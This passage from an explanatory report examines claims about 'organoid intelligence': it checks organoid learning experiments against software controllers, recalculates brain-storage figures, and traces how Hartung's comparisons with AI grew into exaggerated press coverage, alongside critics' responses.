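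*Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, by Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues in California, reports the clearest learning in organoid tissue. The team connected 16 mouse organoids to a simulated cart carrying a hinged pole, which falls unless the cart keeps moving to balance it. Pulses to two neurons signalled the pole's angle, and the firing of two others pushed the cart. When the pole fell, the software checked whether results had been getting worse and, if so, sent a burst of training pulses to a separate set of neurons. It chose which neurons to stimulate either at random or by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, which favoured pairs that had helped before.

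An organoid passed if it kept the pole up for longer than about 20 seconds, which a random software controller almost never did. Organoids passed in 2.3 percent of 15-minute sessions without training pulses, 4.4 percent with random pulses and 22.8 percent with chosen pulses. When the team stopped alternating the methods and used only chosen pulses, the rate rose to 45.4 percent.

UC Santa Cruz's announcement of the published version, *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026), compares 4.5 percent with 46 percent. Judging by the earlier preprint, these figures come from different schedules, and the like-for-like gain was about fivefold rather than tenfold. The random pulses also went to five neurons at a time, while the chosen ones went to two, so the method of choosing was not the only difference.

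The tissue did change, since the readout followed a fixed rule. But the software found out which pulses worked and recorded them, while the organoids returned to their starting level after the 45-minute rest. David Haussler, one of the team's leaders, thinks lasting improvement will probably need organoids with several brain regions. In 2011 PILCO, a conventional program by Deisenroth and Rasmussen, learned a harder version of the task, swinging up a pole and balancing it on a real cart, from less than 20 seconds of experience.

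In the 2022 Pong experiment, flat cultures also performed most of the task. Rallies grew longer in cultures that received feedback on hits and misses than in those that received none. According to Shao and colleagues, software again had a part, because the team used an algorithm to find the neurons most useful for the task. Robbins and colleagues point out that other researchers have since got a non-living hydrogel to improve at Pong, so a rising score is weak evidence of learning without good controls.

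Three of the Pong researchers later came closest to a fair comparison of how well cultures and software learn from limited data. In *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency*, Khajehnejad, Razi and Habibollahi (2024) gave cultures and three reinforcement-learning programs, DQN, A2C and PPO, the same amount of real time to play. The cultures learned faster and did better on several measures, which is the best evidence so far that living neurons can learn from less data. But the three programs normally practise on huge numbers of simulated games, and a program built for scarce data, such as PILCO, would be harder to beat.

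No comparable contest has settled the question for organoids, and researchers have not yet agreed on a test. In 2025 a group at Santa Cruz received $1.9 million to develop one, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Effort aims to uncover the learning and reasoning potential of brain organoids*. The group also wants to compare organoids' learning with that of modern AI.

### How much can a brain store?

The figure of 2,500 terabytes assumes more than 10<sup>15</sup> connections between neurons. The table in *Organoid intelligence (OI)* lists only an eighth as many, 125 trillion synapses, and says that each can store 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish about 26 strengths. There are eight bits in a byte, so:

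125 × 10<sup>12</sup> synapses × 4.7 bits ÷ 8 ≈ 73 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes, or 73 terabytes

The published figure is 34 times higher. Even 10<sup>15</sup> synapses would hold only about 590 terabytes at 4.7 bits each.

The same table gives Frontier a file system of 700 petabytes, or 700,000 terabytes, which is 280 times the published figure for the brain and about 9,500 times the recalculated one. The comparison is easy to miss because the table lists the file system under "memory" and uses the "storage" row to compare synapses with transistors. The brain is far more compact than Frontier, which fills 680 square metres, but manufacturers now sell single solid-state drives that hold 122 terabytes, more than the recalculated figure for the brain.

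Smirnova and colleagues also suggest that brains could match the storage of all US data centres on 1,600 kilowatts, whereas the data centres needed 34 coal-fired plants of 500 megawatts each. At 20 watts per brain, 1,600 kilowatts would power 80,000 brains. If each brain stores 73 terabytes, matching the data centres would take 2.7 million brains and 54 megawatts. This is still about a three-hundredth of the coal plants' output, but data centres use most of their electricity for computing and cooling rather than storage.

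The authors' theoretical figure for an organoid, 800 megabytes, is the brain's 2,500 terabytes divided by three million, the ratio of their sizes. Starting from 73 terabytes for the brain would give 24 megabytes. Both results assume that an organoid has as many synapses for its size as an adult brain, which the authors say elsewhere is not yet clear.

Even an accurate count of synapses would not show how much data a user could save. A program can write any pattern of bits to a chosen location in computer memory and later read it back exactly. In a brain, one experience alters many synapses, and each synapse can contribute to many memories. Nobody has a way to set an organoid's synapses one by one, or to read them all. According to the OI paper, the best electrodes detect fewer than 1 percent of the neurons within their range. An organoid's connections also keep changing as it grows. The paper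 hypothesises that memories could stay stable despite this, but in the pole-balancing experiment they lasted less than an hour.

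## Did Hartung present organoids as a rival to AI or a partner?

He presented them as both, sometimes in the same interview. In the 2023 paper, he and his co-authors raised the possibility of computers more powerful than AI but also described OI as complementary to it. Hartung often made a milder claim to journalists, that living tissue might add something to conventional computers, and he said serious competition was far off, if it came at all. The publicity and headlines emphasized the rivalry more and left out some of the paper's qualifications. By May 2026 Hartung was stressing the limits of biocomputers and suggesting that the research could help engineers design better electronics.

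### Both claims in one paper

*Organoid intelligence (OI)* first presents organoids as a rival to AI. Its opening key point is that living hardware could be faster, more efficient and "more powerful" than both conventional computers and AI. In the conclusion, Smirnova, Hartung and their colleagues aim for a revolution that could overcome many of the limitations of both technologies.

Hartung and his colleagues present the two fields as partners when they explain the name "organoid intelligence" (OI). They write that AI researchers try to make computers more like brains, while OI researchers will try to make a culture of brain cells more like a computer. The fields are complementary in that they start from opposite ends, but their products could still compete.

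OI's dependence on AI is more concrete. Software has to work out from an organoid's signals how an input changed the tissue and how that change affected the output. In Charles River's *The Future of Organoid Intelligence*, a podcast about drug development, Hartung said his group was putting organoids on arrays of 28,000 electrodes, which produce terabytes of data. He said only AI could make sense of the data fast enough, and called OI a "fusion of organoids and AI". He said the aim was to make a culture a little like a tiny computer, but "not a computer".

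In this arrangement, AI is a laboratory instrument, and the organoids do not improve it. Hartung's dream of connecting an AI program to an organoid goes further. He told Hollender he imagined that the organoid would change until it produced meaningful signals for the program, and admitted that this was "a bit of philosophy". He told Mohesenin that the ultimate technological goal was to integrate OI with AI and then "watch the magic". He named no task that the two systems would do better together.

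Smirnova was more specific, but about medicine. She told Fierce Biotech, in *Neuron, meet silicon*, that combining OI with AI could help researchers find drugs for Alzheimer's disease and treat children with developmental disorders, without spending millions on failed trials.

Hartung presented organoids as both a rival and a partner to AI in ZME Science's *Scientists say biocomputers made from tiny brains are the future. Here's why*, published on launch day. He called biological computing the "likely future generation of AI", but wrote that biological AI able to compete with silicon-based AI was "certainly far away, if ever achievable". He also wrote that living components might "possibly complement traditional computers".

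### How both could be true

The claims could be reconciled if organoids rival AI only at certain tasks. Hartung told Hollender that silicon computers are "certainly better with numbers" while brains are better at learning. A biocomputer might beat AI where data are scarce or contradictory, while chips handle arithmetic. This is the most defensible reading of the paper's key point, although the key point is not restricted to certain tasks and organoids have not yet shown this advantage.

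The organoid could also be one part of a larger machine. Smirnova and colleagues sketch a system that combines organoids with digital and neuromorphic hardware (electronics designed to work more like networks of neurons), so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. Such a machine could compete with today's AI even though the organoid inside it worked alongside AI programs. The organoid would be useful only if the machine performed better with it than without it. In the Braille experiment, removing the organoids made almost no difference to the best score.

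Organoids could also be a source of ideas for AI. Hartung told Hollender he hoped to use the brain's principles "to build computers differently", and the paper suggests that OI might lead to new AI algorithms modelled on neurons. The product would then be software or a chip with no living cells, so organoids would not be competing with AI. Engineers would have to measure the product's efficiency directly, because the brain's figures would be a poor guide.

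### From the paper to the headlines

The wording is stronger in the publicity than in the paper. In the paper, biocomputing has "the potential for unprecedented advances", with a caution in the next sentence that most research "remains in its infancy". In Hollender's press release for Frontiers, the authors say the field "promises unprecedented advances", and the word "infancy" appears only near the end. In the paper, training AlphaGo took "about the same" energy as an active adult uses in a decade; in the release, it took "more than" that. Hollender, not Hartung, wrote the release's opening claim that AI's computational power "pales in comparison" with the brain's.

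The Johns Hopkins release relied more on Hartung's own words, quoting him as saying that Frontier had overtaken a single brain only in June 2022, "but using a million times more energy". The paper's figure is a ratio of power, not energy. The release also left out the paper's caveat that its comparisons of brains and computers "serve only as illustrations" of the brain's efficiency.

The release said that biocomputers could begin to ease the energy demands of supercomputing "in the next decade", but it also quoted Hartung as saying that anything "comparable to any type of computer" would take decades. These timescales are hard to reconcile, because a device that can't yet match any computer can hardly take over a supercomputer's work. Better chips based on organoid research might save energy sooner, but the release was describing computers that run on living tissue.

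In the quotation, Hartung placed Frontier in Kentucky, although it is in Tennessee, as the paper correctly says. The Debrief (2023) and *AI Could Be Made Obsolete by 'Biocomputers' Running on Human Brain Cells* repeated the error, as did the Mirror, according to *Organoid Intelligence*, Nerlich's (2024) survey of the coverage. Nerlich thought the line came from an interview with the Mirror, but it matches the press release. The same quotation included the million-fold figure, and reporters who missed the wrong state are unlikely to have checked the arithmetic.

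CNN got the state right in a story that CBS News also ran as *Move over, artificial intelligence. Scientists announce a new 'organoid intelligence' field*. But it misstated the publicity's comparison about dogs and cats, writing that telling one animal from another is something "that a computer cannot" do. Software had been able to do this for about nine years.

The headline about AI becoming obsolete had no basis in what Hartung told the reporter. He said by email that computers and brains "are not the same" and that the promise of OI was "to add some new qualities". The article itself says that biocomputers won't threaten AI anytime soon. The Debrief more faithfully reported that the team wanted to integrate OI with AI rather than replace AI, though it added that the resulting machines could outperform the best supercomputers.

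The biggest change came two years later, when Agarwal wrote in *Scientists want to build 'living' computers* (National Geographic, 2025) that data from the Johns Hopkins research suggested biocomputing could cut AI's energy consumption by "1 million to 10 billion times". The two ends of this range match the paper's ratios for power and for the energy needed to learn a task. Both ratios compare adult humans with machines, and neither is a forecast of what an organoid would save. Agarwal quotes Smirnova elsewhere in the article but does not attribute the figure to her, and does not quote Hartung.

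Agarwal's example is GPT-3, whose training took an estimated 1,300 megawatt-hours of electricity. The article says that a brain needs only a fraction of that for a comparable task. A million-fold saving would reduce the training to 1.3 kilowatt-hours, as much as a 20-watt brain uses in 65 hours. A ten-billion-fold saving would reduce it to what a brain uses in 23 seconds. But a person takes years to learn to read and write well, and in 20 years a brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours, roughly 370 times less than GPT-3's training.

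In the same article, Smirnova was much more cautious. She agreed that cellular computers are not close to the reliability or scale that mainstream computing needs, and said her team would keep using organoids to study neurological conditions for the foreseeable future. Nerlich quotes a journal comment in which Smirnova similarly wrote that OI models "are not yet biocomputers".

Nerlich's survey found only 27 items on OI in a newspaper database by October 2024, including five in the Financial Times and none in The Times or The Guardian. Nerlich found nothing "spectacularly overblown" in the discussion, but thought that talk of intelligence in a dish was risky because it brings science fiction to mind.

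Hartung made the million-fold energy comparison and the statement about AI "reaching a ceiling", and he shares responsibility for the paper's key points. He did not write the headlines or the National Geographic sentence.

### Who the critics were criticising

Several of the scientists who objected to inflated claims were not talking directly about Hartung. Sergiu Pașca, a Stanford neuroscientist who uses organoids to study autism, was referring to start-ups that want to build AI computers from organoids when he told Zimmer (2025) in The New York Times that publicity had "gone way ahead of what's been done". Zimmer's example is Biological Black Box, a Baltimore company that claims to be building "a new computing life form". But Pașca also said that "attributing intelligence to cells in a dish is ludicrous", and this applies equally to "organoid intelligence", the name that Hartung and his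 colleagues invented.

The 2023 paper says that words such as "intelligence" and "sentience" cannot be transferred directly to simple cell cultures, and its glossary gives them weaker meanings. For an organoid, "sentience" means only basic responsiveness to input such as light or heat, a definition broad enough to include a thermostat. These definitions make the paper's wording defensible, but few people who see "sentience" in a headline will read the glossary.

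The following week, researchers at a meeting in Asilomar, California, warned that terms like "organoid intelligence" and other claims by biocomputing firms could cause a backlash, according to STAT's *Why 'organoid intelligence' is causing a stir among scientists* (2025). Part of the full article appears in Lifeboat Foundation's *Brain organoid pioneers fear inflated claims about biocomputing could backfire*. It names Smirnova and her husband, Hartung, as the people behind the term, and says that scientists who had developed organoids to study psychiatric and developmental disorders found the new attention unwelcome.

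*Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), the official report of the 2025 Asilomar Conference, attributes no remarks to individuals. It calls current OI work "highly preliminary" and says that hype can start with researchers who oversell their findings to win funding, or with university press offices that favour dramatic possibilities over technical details, as well as with journalists. It also suggests that journals set guidelines to keep press releases accurate. Such guidelines might not have been enough for the OI paper, because the publisher wrote one of the releases itself.

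An earlier dispute concerned Cortical Labs. Fierce Biotech reported that on 1 March 2023, the day after the OI launch, a group of neuroscientists argued in a published letter that Brett Kagan's Pong paper oversold weak results with words such as "sentience". Kagan and his co-authors denied this. The letter was not about Hartung, but Kagan is a co-author of the OI paper, and Hartung used the Pong result as his evidence that cultures can learn.

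Tony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Zimmer that attempts to match silicon-based AI with organoids, such as Feng Guo's Brainoware, are "fundamentally misguided", because neurons evolved for particular biological tasks and can't be turned into an all-purpose computer. Guo replied to a different worry, that organoids die, which he called a typical engineering problem. Zador's argument counts against organoids as a general replacement for AI, but much less against using them as specialised components. People do learn things evolution did not prepare them for, such as Go and algebra, but they learn with a whole brain, so this doesn't show that an organoid could do the same.

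### The case for the defence

Hartung's best defence is that he said from the start that useful biocomputers were a long way off. He told Fierce Biotech that running a laptop on a brain was "not going to happen", and in Team Consulting's *Brain in a dish* (2024) he called any actual biological computation "science fiction" for now, though he added that many everyday technologies once were too. In the list of OI's uses he gave Hollender, computing came third, after basic neuroscience and drug and chemical testing.

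His short-term forecasts were less cautious. In early 2023 the team expected to have a reproducible system for modelling learning within one to two years, and that July Hartung told Mohesenin to expect "a lot in the next year". By 2025 the group had strengthened connections in its organoids but had not reported one that learned a task.

He gave a practical reason for publicising OI so early. In the Johns Hopkins release, he said the work would be "much more difficult" without new funding programmes. Research that takes decades has to win support before it has results, but that need also gives scientists a motive to oversell, as the Asilomar report points out. The National Science Foundation and the US defence research agency DARPA have since put millions of dollars into organoid biocomputing, even though most scientists remained sceptical, according to STAT's *What would 'organoid intelligence'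 look like?* (2025).

Hartung also points to what the team calls embedded ethics. An ethicist attends all his laboratory's meetings to identify problems such as privacy or possible consciousness before they arise, according to Spichak (2026), in *Biocomputing*. This is a serious answer to fears about conscious tissue, but it does little about exaggerated performance claims, because checking comparisons of power use or training examples requires engineers.

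According to the paper's disclosures, Hartung receives patent royalties from AxoSim and advises the company. Smirnova also advises AxoSim, and Kagan holds shares in Cortical Labs. Hartung could gain from wider use of brain organoids in drug testing as well as in computing. That is a reason to check his claims independently, but it is not evidence that they are wrong.

### His position in 2026

By May 2026 Hartung was describing a much narrower role for biocomputers. He told Spichak that a system able to learn might need several years of training, as people do, and that this would limit its uses. This does not contradict his earlier claims about data, since a brain can learn from few examples and still take a long time. But it weakens the case for organoids as a rival to AI, because nobody can copy what one organoid has learned into another, whereas a company can train a program once and copy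 it to a million machines.

The tissue would also have to live long enough to be trained. Cortical Labs' commercial units keep cells alive for up to six months, according to Agarwal. Zimmer reported that Paola Arlotta's laboratory at Harvard has organoids that are seven years old, but experienced staff have kept those in dishes, and they have not been used in a computer.

Hartung thought the research could help engineers develop neuromorphic computing. This builds on a hope he had expressed to Hollender in 2023 and resembles Magliaro and Ahluwalia's recommendation that year to copy an organoid's wiring into electronics. Hartung said experiments were still "so far away" from producing anything that should concern ethicists.

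The people selling biocomputers were more optimistic. Kagan told Spichak that biological networks handle noisy data better than AI and learn from substantially less input. Fred Jordan, co-founder of FinalSpark, predicted that in ten years biocomputers would be "way more useful than quantum computers today". But he considered training the biggest challenge, because an organoid's cells keep firing and changing without any input, while an artificial network's connections stay fixed until somebody reprograms them.
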